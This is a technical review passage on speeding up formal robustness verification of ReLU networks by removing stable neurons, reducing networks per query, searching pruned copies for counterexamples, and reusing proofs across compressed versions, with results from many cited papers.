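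None of these methods guarantees the smallest possible network. Two neurons that compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, 2x1 − 2x2) are redundant, because the second output is always twice the first. LEO would keep both, since neither is stable on [0, 1]². *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the fewest neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

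Romanello and Piazza (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, look for exact redundancy by adapting lumpability, a condition under which states of a Markov chain can be merged. Their method needs neither data nor fine-tuning. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) measures savings in storage rather than in neurons. It also finds that transformations that preserve the function exactly, such as reordering channels or rescaling neighbouring layers, give fairly modest savings.

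### Why weight size and training data are poor substitutes

Proving stability takes a lot of computation. Magnitude pruning takes less, but it does not remove all the same connections. Serra, Yu and colleagues compared it with exact compression at the same pruning rate. On average, magnitude pruning would have kept 18% of the connections that exact compression removed, which was 10% of all the connections in the network. It would have removed other connections instead, and some of those presumably affected the output.

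Some of the harmless connections were among the largest in the network, so magnitude pruning would have reached them only after removing 99% of the weights. For example, a neuron with the pre-activation −2x1 − 3x2 − 0.1 has large weights, but it is off everywhere in [0, 1]², so removing them doesn't change the output.

Another shortcut is to skip the solver and treat a neuron as stable if it never changed state across the training images. This marked 32% of the neurons as stable on MNIST, 41% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. Between 0.6% and 1.2% of the marked neurons changed state on the test images.

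Serra, Yu and colleagues also tried the shortcut on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where the full method would have been too slow. About 1% of the marked neurons changed state on the test images, and for most penalties, removing those neurons as well had no net effect on accuracy. The network also shrank less than the number of removed neurons suggests, because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at many positions. One can blank out the positions where the filter is always off, but must keep its weights if it is on at any other position.

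An error rate of 1% is fine for a smaller classifier but less reassuring for verification, which has to cover the worst perturbation as well as ordinary test images. A neuron that stays off for all 70,000 MNIST images may switch on for a perturbed image, and a counterexample may depend on that neuron being on.

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, deliberately allow the output to change. They sample inputs to find neurons that are almost always off, shift their biases until they are stable, and delete them. They then merge neurons that switch on and off together, and finally stabilize those that are almost always on. They adjust the rest of the network to compensate for the error. On a chemical plant design problem containing three networks, this cut the solver's time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference.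 They did not test the method on verification, where a proof about the reduced network might not hold for the original if the output changed even slightly.

### One compression for every query

Unlike the methods in the earlier sections, exact compression over the whole domain D produces a single smaller network that can replace the original in every robustness query. A neuron that never switches anywhere in D also never switches in any smaller region inside D, so the compressed network agrees with the original in the region around every image. Any proof or counterexample found for the compressed network therefore also holds for the original.

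The query must stay inside D. A robustness query that lets a black pixel fall to −0.1 goes beyond [0, 1]^784, where the two networks may differ. Serra, Yu and colleagues also tried a narrower domain, in which a digit's pixel values must sum to between 15 and 320, as they do in the dataset. This made ISA about 18% faster on average. But with ε = 0.1, an attacker can change the sum by up to 78, so some perturbed images would fall outside this domain.

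When many queries share one compression, the compression time per query is small. For two layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, compression takes 3.5 seconds, or 0.35 milliseconds per image over 10,000 test images. For five layers, it takes 3,000 seconds, or 0.3 seconds per image.

The saving per query is harder to estimate because verifiers already omit binary variables for neurons they prove stable, as *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) describes. A neuron that is stable over all of D is also stable around each image, where bounds are much tighter, so the verifier will usually prove it stable anyway.

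Interval arithmetic is exact in the first layer, so it identifies every stable neuron there, and most of the removable neurons seem to be in that layer. In the two-layer CIFAR-10 networks, ISA removed 31% of the neurons and 56% of the connections. These percentages are consistent only if about 56 of the 62 removed neurons were in the first layer, where each has 3,072 incoming weights. The solver's computationally intensive proofs therefore allowed about six more neurons to be removed per network.

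The worst-case running time that Zhou and colleagues give in *Clip-and-Verify* supports the same conclusion. It is the time needed to compute bounds for one subproblem, multiplied by an exponential factor that depends only on the unstable neurons. Deleting neurons already proved stable therefore reduces the time per subproblem but not the exponential factor.

A MILP verifier should therefore save mostly build time, since it has fewer neurons to bound and fewer constraints to write. That can still be worthwhile, since build time exceeded solve time in Xiao and colleagues' fully pruned digit classifier. Solve time should change less, because a solver's preprocessing can already discard variables fixed at zero. A GPU verifier might gain more, because it recomputes bounds for every subproblem and exact compression gives it smaller dense matrices.

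Removing stable neurons could also reduce solve time in one case. ISA may prove that a neuron in a later layer is stable when the verifier's quick bounds around an image are too loose to show it. With that neuron removed, the verifier would need one fewer binary variable. A list of the stably active neurons could help for the same reason, even if none of them can be merged. In LEO's most heavily penalized networks, the list would have covered 93 of the 200 neurons. How often the verifier would fail to prove these neurons stable without the list is unknown.

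*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* uses the same kind of information during the search. Its verifier, VeriStable, tries to prove neurons stable and sets the state of those it proves stable instead of guessing it. It starts with neurons that have a bound close to zero, because a slightly tighter bound may be enough to prove them stable.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam report only how long the compression took, as does the 2021 paper, and neither timed a verifier before and after compression. Plate and colleagues write that exact compression results in smaller optimization problems "and hence in a computational speedup", but the LEO paper, which they cite, does not measure one.

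The networks in these experiments also differ from those people usually verify for robustness. They were fully connected, had at most 1,600 hidden neurons, and had no adversarial training. They were trained with stronger penalties, too. Xiao and colleagues' L1 constant of 0.00002 cut the number of unstable neurons around each digit to a third, but at 0.000025 ISA found nothing to remove in any of the MNIST classifiers. The comparison is rough because the training differed in other ways, but it suggests that a penalty can make a network much easier to verify around individual images even when it is far too weak to make any neuron stable over the whole domain.

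Far more neurons are stable within a region around a single image. Zhong and colleagues did measure verification time in this setting, and α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times as fast on average after exact removal of the stable neurons. However, each reduced network was valid only for its own region.

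## Removing neurons for a restricted set of inputs

A neuron that switches on and off over the whole input domain may keep one state throughout a small part of it. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation is x1 − x2 + 0.2 and each input ranges from 0 to 1. The pre-activation then ranges from −0.8 to 1.2, so the neuron is unstable. If each input can move by only 0.1 from a given point, whether the neuron keeps one state depends on that point.

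| Centre of the box | Range of the pre-activation | State |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.4 to 0.8 | Stably active |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 to −0.2 | Stably inactive |
| (0.4, 0.6) | −0.2 to 0.2 | Unstable |

In the first box, one can replace the ReLU with its pre-activation and remove the neuron without changing the output. Outside the box, the replacement may be wrong. For example, it gives −0.4 instead of 0 at (0.2, 0.8). A proof about the reduced network therefore applies to the original only inside the box, which is enough for a robustness query because it concerns only one such box.

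### Finding removable neurons with Marabou

In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019), Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues removed neurons that are off over the whole input domain. Their results provide a baseline for removing neurons over smaller regions. They used 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

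They first ran 20,000 random inputs through each network and ruled out any neuron that turned on for at least one of them, which left 1,069 of the 13,500 neurons as candidates for removal. For each candidate, they cut the network off at that neuron, since later layers cannot affect it, and used the exact verifier Marabou to search for an input that turns it on. Each search had a four-hour limit.

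Marabou proved that 535 candidates could be removed, found an activating input for 15, and ran out of time on 519. Of the 550 candidates it settled, 97% were removable, so the random inputs predicted removability well. Many of the other 519 may also have been removable, but this is uncertain because they were evidently harder to settle.

Gokulanathan and colleagues removed 4% of the neurons across all the networks, and at most 29 of the 300 in any one network. Just the searches that timed out took about 2,076 hours of computation, or 46 hours per network, although searches can run in parallel.

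They describe the smaller networks as completely equivalent to the originals, which is slightly too strong. Marabou could not search for an output different from zero, so they searched for one of at least 0.01. A failed search proves only that the neuron's output stays below 0.01. Changing this threshold made almost no difference to which neurons they removed.

### Exact and approximate redundancy

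*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) extends this approach to neurons that are not always off. The method replaces a neuron's ReLU with a linear function and then folds the neuron into the next layer. The paper defines four kinds of redundancy that allow this.

| Redundancy | Condition | Effect on the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | The neuron is stable | None |
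| Forward | The change cancels out by a given later layer | None |
| Result-preserving | Every input keeps its label | Scores can change, but labels cannot |
| Relaxed | The linear function stays close to the ReLU | Scores can change by a bounded amount |

Forward redundancy can apply to unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron computes h = max(0, x), where x is between −1 and 1, and feeds two neurons that compute max(0, h + 5) and max(0, h + 2). If the network's output is the first of these minus the second, it is always 3, so replacing h with zero can change the values of both later neurons but not the output.

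Result-preserving redundancy is enough for robustness, which concerns only the label. But this redundancy is difficult to prove, because the verifier must compare two copies of the network and show that they always assign the same label.

For relaxed redundancy, Lahav and Katz choose the line with the smallest maximum error. If the pre-activation g ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, this line is

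u·g/(u − l) − l·u/(2(u − l)),

and its maximum error is −l·u/(2(u − l)). For the range [−1, 1] the error is 0.25, and for [−0.1, 0.9] it is 0.045. A neuron that is nearly stable therefore costs little to remove.

Errors from several removed neurons add up, and the weights of later layers can magnify them. Over the whole input domain of the ACAS Xu networks, removing only stable neurons eliminated 4.2% of neurons. Allowing an error of 0.001 per neuron raised this to 4.6%, with a bound of 2.64 on the output error. Allowing 0.01 raised it to 4.9%, but the bound grew to 525. Lahav and Katz say these bounds are far from tight, so the actual errors may be much smaller.

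### Slicing the input domain

Few neurons were removable over the whole domain, so Lahav and Katz split the range of each of the five inputs into eight equal parts. This gives 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, and they simplified a separate copy of the network for each one. To evaluate an input vector, one finds the box that contains it and runs that box's network.

Lahav and Katz first computed bounds for each neuron with a MILP solver, limited to ten seconds per bound. Across all the boxes, this proved an average of 67.3% of the neurons stable. They then ran the full procedure on 50 randomly chosen boxes and removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons, of which 70.2 percentage points were stable neurons and 12.3 were result-preserving ones. Over the whole domain, stable neurons had accounted for 4.2 percentage points. In some boxes they removed every neuron, which left a linear function, but in another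 they removed only 58%.

The MILP bounds found nearly all the stable neurons in these 50 boxes, 68.5% of all neurons out of an eventual 70.2%. Random inputs then showed that most of the remaining neurons were unstable, and Marabou proved only another 1.7% stable. About 15 neurons per box needed a Marabou query, each with a four-hour limit, so the queries for a single box could take up to 60 hours. This helps explain why Lahav and Katz ran the full procedure on so few boxes.

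They did not measure whether slicing speeds up verification. Their main aim was to evaluate networks faster, which meant storing many of them. Verifying a property over the whole domain would still require a proof for every box.

Slicing also becomes impractical with many inputs. Splitting each pixel's range in two for a 784-pixel digit image would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes. Lahav and Katz suggest slicing the values of a small intermediate layer instead, but they did not try this.

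### A new network for every query

Robustness queries avoid this problem because each one already specifies a small box. Zhong and colleagues build a reduced network for that box and pass it to an existing verifier. They find stable neurons with CROWN, a fast bound propagation method that runs on a GPU, then delete the inactive ones and merge the active ones.

In their example, two inputs range over [−1, 1] and feed five hidden neurons, of which one is stably inactive, three are stably active and one is unstable. Let h be the unstable neuron's output. Substituting the linear functions of the three stably active neurons gives the network's two outputs:

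- y1 = x1 − x2 + 1 − h
- y2 = 3x1 + x2 + 7 + h

Computing these directly would require connections from the inputs that skip the hidden layer, and many verifiers do not support such connections. Zhong and colleagues therefore create two new hidden neurons:

- m1 = max(0, x1 − x2 + 2)
- m2 = max(0, 3x1 + x2 + 7)

The second neuron is always on because its pre-activation is never below 3. The first neuron's pre-activation, x1 − x2 + 1, can fall to −1, so its bias is raised by 1 to keep it on as well. The next layer then computes y1 = m1 − 1 − h, which subtracts the extra 1, and y2 = m2 + h. The reduced layer has three neurons instead of five and gives the same outputs for every input in the box.

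A layer's stably active neurons can be merged into new neurons. If W contains the incoming weights of the stably active neurons and V their outgoing weights, the new neurons have incoming weights VW. Each new neuron passes its value to one neuron in the next layer with a weight of 1, so merging reduces the number of neurons only when there are more stably active neurons than neurons in the next layer.

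They also convert convolutional and residual networks into ordinary fully connected ones. In a residual network, some connections carry values past one or more layers. The converted network instead passes these values through the skipped layers using extra neurons that are always on. Some verifiers can then handle networks that they otherwise could not.

### Measured speedups

Zhong and colleagues tested 359 robustness queries on 12 image classifiers. They excluded queries with a known counterexample, so the results mainly measure the time needed for proofs. They used two exact verifiers, α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, with a limit of 300 seconds per query, and one incomplete verifier, PRIMA, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. PRIMA considers several ReLUs together and uses linear programs or MILPs to tighten neuron bounds.

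The table shows seven of the classifiers, with each verifier's mean time before and after reduction.

| Classifier | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 1,536 → 992 | 101 → 90 s | 53 → 48 s | 300 → 282 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 → 3,251 | 43 → 26 s | Unsupported → 49 s | 353 → 75 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 → 567 | 13.5 → 11.8 s | 27 → 23 s | 54 → 10 s |
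| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 → 6,495 | 27 → 20 s | – | 228 → 282 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 11,364 → 4,655 | 40 → 30 s | 129 → 83 s | 537 → 460 s |
| CIFAR-100, medium residual | 55,460 → 2,395 | 23 → 9 s | 70 → 21 s | All timed out → 136 s |
| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 → 7,207 | 14 → 6 s | – | All timed out → 244 s |

Where a verifier worked on both versions, the times cover only the queries it finished on both. Zhong and colleagues did not run VeriNet on the networks marked with a dash because those networks exceeded the limits of their free solver licence.

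Across all 12 classifiers, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and up to 95 times fewer for a single query. α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times as fast on average, and its timeouts fell from 24 to 13.

VeriNet ran 1.65 times as fast and proved 25.9% more queries. But 18 of the 21 additional proofs were for two convolutional networks that VeriNet could not load in their original form. On the other six networks, the number of proofs rose only from 81 to 84.

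PRIMA's average speedup was 1.99, but two networks with speedups of about five account for much of this, and the median was only 1.2. PRIMA also proved 98 queries instead of 61. Of the 37 additional proofs, 21 were for the two CIFAR-100 networks, where it had previously timed out on every query.

### The cost of reduction

Computing the bounds and building the reduced network took from 0.14 seconds for the smallest network to 3.5 seconds for the largest. Zhong and colleagues also tried α-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds. On the smallest network, it left 901 neurons instead of 992 but took 3.1 seconds instead of 0.14. On the large CIFAR-10 network, it removed only about 44 more neurons and took 4.8 seconds instead of 0.4.

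It is unclear whether the verification times include the time spent on the reduction. If they do not, adding it lowers the speedup of α,β-CROWN on the largest network from 2.5 to about 1.6.

Reduction also introduces rounding errors when it multiplies weight matrices. The reduced network is exactly equivalent in real arithmetic, but its computed outputs may differ slightly from the original's.

### Why the verifiers still gain

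α,β-CROWN does not split neurons that it has proved stable, so it might seem to gain nothing from their removal. However, these neurons still take part in the computation of bounds. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 neurons each, of which 100 are unstable, and reduction leaves 200 neurons in each. The verifier would not split the 900 stable neurons in either case. Without reduction, though, each pass uses a matrix of 1,000,000 weights between these layers instead of 40,000. A branch-and-bound search may repeat this work for thousands of subproblems.

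The worst-case number of subproblems stays the same, though, which helps explain why a tenfold reduction in ReLUs made α,β-CROWN only 1.5 times as fast.

The benefit also depends on how a verifier computes bounds. According to Zhong and colleagues, PRIMA's method takes time proportional to the cube of the layer width, while the running time of α,β-CROWN's method depends less on the number of intermediate neurons. On the small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, which shrank elevenfold, PRIMA became 5.3 times as fast, while α,β-CROWN became only 1.14 times as fast.

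### When reduction does not pay

Removing neurons speeds up verification only slightly when most neurons are unstable over the input box. The fully connected MNIST network kept 65% of its ReLUs, and both exact verifiers became only about 1.1 times as fast. For queries that are already quick, the reduction may take more time than it saves.

Converting convolutional layers into fully connected ones can cancel some of the gain from removing neurons. Convolutions have fast GPU implementations, while the fully connected version has a separate weight for every connection, so it may take longer to evaluate even with fewer neurons.

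Reducing the network also changes the structure that α,β-CROWN and VeriNet use to decide which neuron to split next. The verifiers may then choose different subproblems, which could make the search shorter or longer.

PRIMA took longer on one reduced network, the large convolutional one for CIFAR-10, because it checked more classes. It checks the rival classes one at a time and stops work on an image at the first class it can't rule out. On the reduced network, it ruled out classes that had previously stopped it, so it went on to check the rest. The average time rose from 228 to 282 seconds, and the number of proofs rose from 5 to 14.

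### Removing neurons in semidefinite programs

Removing inactive neurons is now common in verification with semidefinite programming (SDP). *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls it "popular preprocessing" and uses α-CROWN to find the inactive neurons.

Removing stably active neurons, by contrast, loosens the relaxation in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*. The method substitutes their linear functions directly, without creating merged neurons, and this substitution introduces products of variables from non-adjacent layers. To keep its matrices small, the method replaces these products with upper and lower bounds.

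The time saved can still be large. It was over 60% for one of the three SDP methods tested when stably active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than 1.5 to 1. The relaxation also lost less precision when more of the neurons were stable.

Removing neurons this way could be useful in a branch-and-bound search, where each split shrinks the region and makes more neurons stable. Zhong and colleagues reduce the network only once, before the search. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* proposes removing stable neurons again in each subproblem, so the semidefinite programs shrink as the search goes deeper, but leaves this to future work.

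### Removing unstable neurons at the cost of precision

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, also build a smaller network for each query, but its possible outputs include all of the original's and may include others. They group neurons whose outputs stay close to the same value, delete them, and add their possible contributions to the next layer's bias, which becomes an interval.

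For example, suppose two neurons have outputs between 0.48 and 0.52 and feed the same neuron with weights of 2 and −1. Their combined contribution lies in [0.44, 0.56], so the method can replace both with that interval. It can even remove an unstable neuron if a narrow interval covers its output. For instance, a pre-activation between −0.3 and 0.01 gives an output between 0 and 0.01.

Any proof for this reduced network holds for the original, but an apparent counterexample may come from the added intervals. The method therefore starts with a very small network and adds neurons back each time a proof fails, if necessary until it has restored the original.

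Ladner and Althoff could remove more neurons when the input region was smaller. On a digit classifier with six layers of 200 ReLUs, the reduced network kept 55% of the neurons at ε = 0.005, 36% at 0.002 and 28% at 0.001. At this setting, they could still verify every image they could verify with the original network. Most of the deleted neurons were stably inactive.

A network reduced for one box of inputs remains valid for every box inside it. Ladner and Althoff used this to verify an ACAS Xu property by repeatedly splitting the input region. They reduced the network once, to 61% of its neurons, and reused it for every part. The average verification time, including the reduction, fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

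Neighbouring pixels in an image often have similar values, so grouping them can also speed up verification. On a convolutional digit classifier with smooth sigmoid activations instead of ReLUs, grouping reduced the number of inputs from 784 to 28 on average, and verification time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

### Fewer binary variables for unstable neurons

*SART* (2026) instead keeps the unstable neurons and reduces the number of binary variables they need. It separates weights by sign and rewrites each ReLU with an absolute value, as max(0, g) = (g + |g|)/2.

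An unstable neuron may not need its own binary variable. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has pre-activation g and output h, and h has a positive weight in the margin that the verifier minimizes. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g are then enough, because the solver lowers h until it equals the larger of 0 and g. If the weight is negative, the solver raises h, so the encoding still needs a binary variable to stop h from exceeding the true ReLU output.

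## Searching a pruned copy for faults in the original network

Sometimes the network to be verified is already in use and cannot be replaced with a pruned one. A pruned copy can still help, because a solver can search it for counterexamples faster, and those it finds are easy to test on the original. In a small-scale test by Cacciola and colleagues, every counterexample found in a pruned digit classifier at the larger perturbation limit also fooled the unpruned one. Pham and colleagues later turned this idea into a method and tested it on many more networks.

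### The search

Each problem starts with a training image of class c and a chosen rival class r. The changes to all the pixels may total at most ε, which lies between 4.5 and 5.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn four or five black pixels white. The MILP maximizes the rival's score minus the correct class's score, and any permitted image that makes this difference positive is a counterexample.

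The algorithm has four steps:

1. Prune a copy of the network.
2. Run Gurobi on the copy's MILP.
3. Whenever Gurobi finds a solution, run that image through the original network.
4. If the original gives r a higher score than c, stop and return the image. Otherwise, let Gurobi continue.

Step 3 takes almost no time because it evaluates the original network only once. The algorithm tests every solution, including images that the copy classifies correctly. The copy therefore only has to guide the solver towards images that the original misclassifies.

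### How often the copy was faster

Pham and colleagues trained 160 networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and set one problem for each network. They made 40 pruned copies of every network by varying the pruning rate (five values), the pruning method (magnitude or random), what was pruned (weights or whole neurons), and whether the copy was fine-tuned. Including the originals, this gave 6,560 MILPs, each with a 300-second time limit.

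The table shows the share of the 160 problems on which searching the pruned copy led to a counterexample sooner than searching the original directly. It covers only magnitude pruning and excludes fine-tuning time.

| What was removed | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no fine-tuning | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Weights, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
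| Neurons, no fine-tuning | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Neurons, fine-tuned | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

Problems where both searches timed out count as ties, so a share just below 50% does not mean the direct search usually won.

Heavier pruning made successful searches much faster but also caused more timeouts. On MNIST, where the direct search sometimes timed out, light pruning led to fewer timeouts. Random weight pruning did worse than magnitude pruning, and the gap widened as the pruning rate rose.

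### Why fine-tuning often did not help

Without fine-tuning, some copies had accuracy close to 10% on ten classes, barely better than guessing, but they still led the solver to counterexamples. A useful copy has to share the original's weaknesses, and it can do this while misclassifying most images. Fine-tuning changes the remaining weights to recover accuracy, which may move the copy's weaknesses. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is why fine-tuning reduced the number of wins at every rate of neuron pruning.

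For weight pruning, the evidence against fine-tuning is weaker than the abstract suggests. Pruning without fine-tuning came out ahead by three problems at 30% sparsity and by one at 50%, but pruning with fine-tuning came out ahead by six at 90% and by 16 at 95%.

When the time for fine-tuning was included, however, searching the original network directly was generally faster. The copies went through five rounds of pruning with five epochs of retraining each, or 25 epochs in total, whereas the original MNIST networks had trained for only five. Fine-tuning could still save time overall if many problems shared one copy, but each network in this experiment had only one problem. Fine-tuning also requires training data, which someone verifying another developer's network may not have.

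### Limits of the experiment

The fine-tuned copies with 90% of their weights removed won 154 of the 160 problems, so at least 154 had a counterexample. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about robust networks, where searching the copy would take time and find no counterexample.

Pham and colleagues also compared their method only with running Gurobi on the original network. Attacks such as PGD find counterexamples too, usually in far less time than a MILP solver needs. The pruned copy would be most useful on problems where such attacks fail, but the experiment did not examine these separately.

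It is also unclear how well the method would work on larger networks. With combined weight and neuron pruning at 50% and no fine-tuning, searching the copy beat searching the original on 84.4% of problems for networks with two hidden layers, but only 65.6% for those with four. This is discouraging because deeper networks are usually the ones a direct search struggles with.

A second task gave the opposite result. Pham and colleagues searched for the largest output of each of 180 untrained networks with random weights, allowing ten minutes per search. Searching a copy with 95% of the weights removed led to a better solution than searching the original directly for 82.2% of the five-layer networks and 24.4% of the two-layer networks. Maximizing an output has no natural stopping point, so on the large networks both searches probably ran out of time, which made the copy's faster search a greater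 advantage.

### Why a robust copy proves nothing by itself

A counterexample found in the pruned copy is easy to check on the original network. But if Gurobi searches the whole copy and finds none, that does not by itself prove that the original has none. Pruning can make a network more or less robust, so the copy's robustness is not a reliable sign of the original's.

If a counterexample for the pruned copy is not one for the original network, it does no harm, because evaluating the original once on that input reveals this and the search continues.

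### When a proof does carry over

A proof about the copy does carry over under the condition described earlier: pruning changes no class score by more than some amount d anywhere in the region, and the copy's margin over every rival always exceeds 2d. To derive it, let f_k(x) be the original's score for class k and p_k(x) the copy's. For every class and every permitted input,

|f_k(x) − p_k(x)| ≤ d.

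In the worst case, the original scores the correct class c lower than the copy does by d, and a rival r higher by d. Therefore

f_c(x) − f_r(x) ≥ (p_c(x) − d) − (p_r(x) + d) = p_c(x) − p_r(x) − 2d.

For example, if the copy's margin is at least 0.5 and d = 0.2, the original's margin is at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1. With d = 0.3, the lower bound is −0.1, so the original's margin could be positive or negative. After exact compression, d is zero, so if the copy's margin is positive, the original's is too.

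The condition can be stricter than necessary. If pruning lowers every score by 0.3, then d = 0.3 but all the margins stay the same. Directly bounding the change in the margin avoids this problem, and that change is never more than 2d.

### Bounding the difference

Comparing the two networks on test images does not give a valid d, because the difference may be larger at an untested input. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks ever differ by at least a given amount is NP-complete, like ordinary verification. In the extreme case where pruning removes every weight in the last layer, the copy's scores are constant, so bounding the difference is as hard as bounding the original's scores.

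One way to find d is to put both networks into a single MILP with shared inputs. This is reportedly workable for small cases, such as two digit classifiers with 84 ReLUs in total and 64-pixel images. Combining two networks adds neurons to split, many of them in nearly identical pairs. Splitting both members of a pair can leave a very thin slice of the input region, where LP solvers are prone to numerical errors.

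Differential verification tracks the difference between the original network and its pruned copy layer by layer. *ReluDiff* (2020) uses it to try to prove that their outputs differ by less than a chosen limit. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is x1 + 0.1·x2 in the original and x1 in the copy, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Bounding the neurons separately gives [−1.1, 1.1] and [−1, 1], which allows a difference of up to 2.1. Subtracting first leaves 0.1·x2, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value. Applying a ReLU to both cannot increase this difference.

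In later layers, let W be the original's weights, W′ the copy's, and h and h′ the two networks' outputs from the previous layer. If the biases are the same, the pre-activations differ by

Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the weights pruned in the current layer. Without fine-tuning, W − W′ contains only the pruned weights, which are small under magnitude pruning. Fine-tuning also changes the remaining weights, so it may make d larger.

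Teuber, Kern and colleagues (*Revisiting Differential Verification*, 2024) built VeryDiff, a faster tool of this kind. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold. But tracking differences did not help prove that two networks always choose the same label, a result that would carry a robustness proof from one to the other without any margin condition. They argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general.

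For a single image, it may be simpler to verify the original network than to verify the pruned copy and then bound the difference between their outputs. A bound over the whole input domain could be used for many images, but it might be as loose as the output bounds that Lahav and Katz obtained over the whole domain.

### Reusing intermediate results

Several methods work in the other direction, using a proof about the original network to verify a compressed version faster. This suits a developer who has verified a network and then prunes it for deployment.

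*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) mainly considers attacks that involve many separate regions for each image. For example, an attacker may replace any 2 × 2 patch of a digit image, which gives 729 positions to verify. The paper's tool, FANC, creates boxes called templates at an intermediate layer of the original network. If that layer's outputs lie inside a template, the verifier has already proved that the network will choose the correct class.

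For the pruned network, FANC enlarges the templates slightly and checks that each one still guarantees the correct class. It then computes bounds for each patch up to the intermediate layer. If the bounds fit inside a valid template, the proof for that patch is complete. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the output as it normally would.

The table gives the speedup over DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, at different pruning rates. In the convolutional networks, only the fully connected layers were pruned. The last column covers the original and nine pruned versions together and includes the time to create the templates.

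| Network | Unpruned | 50% | 70% | 90% | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.80× | 2.77× | 1.09× | 0.99× | 1.73× |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.50× | 1.51× | 1.48× | 0.97× | 1.36× |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.87× | 1.55× | 1.40× | 1.16× | 1.46× |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.41× | 1.44× | 1.41× | 1.31× | 1.36× |

The speedup on the unpruned networks shows that much of the gain comes from sharing templates among patches. On the fully connected MNIST network at 50% pruning, DeepZ took 29.8 seconds and FANC took 10.8. Creating the templates had taken another 11.2 seconds. Reusing them for the pruned network saved that time, but FANC would still have been faster than DeepZ if it had created new ones.

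This also limits FANC on the usual robustness question, in which every pixel may change by up to ε. Each image then has only one region, so no other queries can share its template, and Ugare and colleagues report no overall speedup.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found that the share of queries that fit inside a template varies widely, and that in some settings templates are very unlikely to save time. Their method, FastCert, skips templates in those settings and was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier template method.

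### Reusing the search tree

An exact verifier's run produces a record of which neurons it split. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses this record to verify a changed version of the network. If the original proof needed four splits, the verifier computed bounds for nine subproblems and proved five of them without splitting further. These five cover the whole input region, so IVAN can start with them and skip the other four. If IVAN can't prove one of the five for the changed network, it splits that subproblem further.

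IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time and favours neurons whose splits worked well. In the best case, this shrank the search tree from 345 subproblems to 28 and cut the time from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. The average speedup was 2.4-fold on image classifiers and 3.8-fold on the ACAS Xu networks.

These results are for quantized networks, with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits. IVAN was not tested on pruned networks. When every weight was instead changed at random by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting afresh, but at 10% it was slower on four of five networks.

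They consider even the 2% change larger than pruning usually causes. That seems true only of light pruning. If the weights' magnitudes are evenly spread, removing the smallest 14% of weights takes away about 2% of the total magnitude, and removing the smallest 32% takes away about 10%. Pruning at the rates Pham and colleagues used could therefore change a network too much for the old search tree to help, although removing small weights may do less harm than changing all of them at random.

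### Reusing contradictions

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) saves the reasons parts of the search failed. Suppose a solver shows that no counterexample exists with neurons 1 and 2 off and neuron 3 on. The solver then drops these conditions one at a time to see which are needed. If having neuron 1 off is enough to rule out a counterexample, that condition eliminates four of the eight combinations of the three neurons. A set of contradictory conditions that can't be reduced further is called a minimal unsat core.

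MUC-G4 checks whether each core is still contradictory on the compressed network. If it is, MUC-G4 skips every combination that contains the core. Otherwise, it searches those combinations. Unlike IVAN, it can handle deleted neurons as well as changed weights.

Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small digit classifiers, the largest with 200 hidden neurons, and tested four images on each at ε = 0.1. At least 80% of the cores still held in about 47% of the cases, but at most 20% did in another 17%. Using the cores gave an average speedup of 9.2 times, although three problems took much longer with them. On quantized ACAS Xu networks, where more of the cores still held, the average speedup was 14.1 times.

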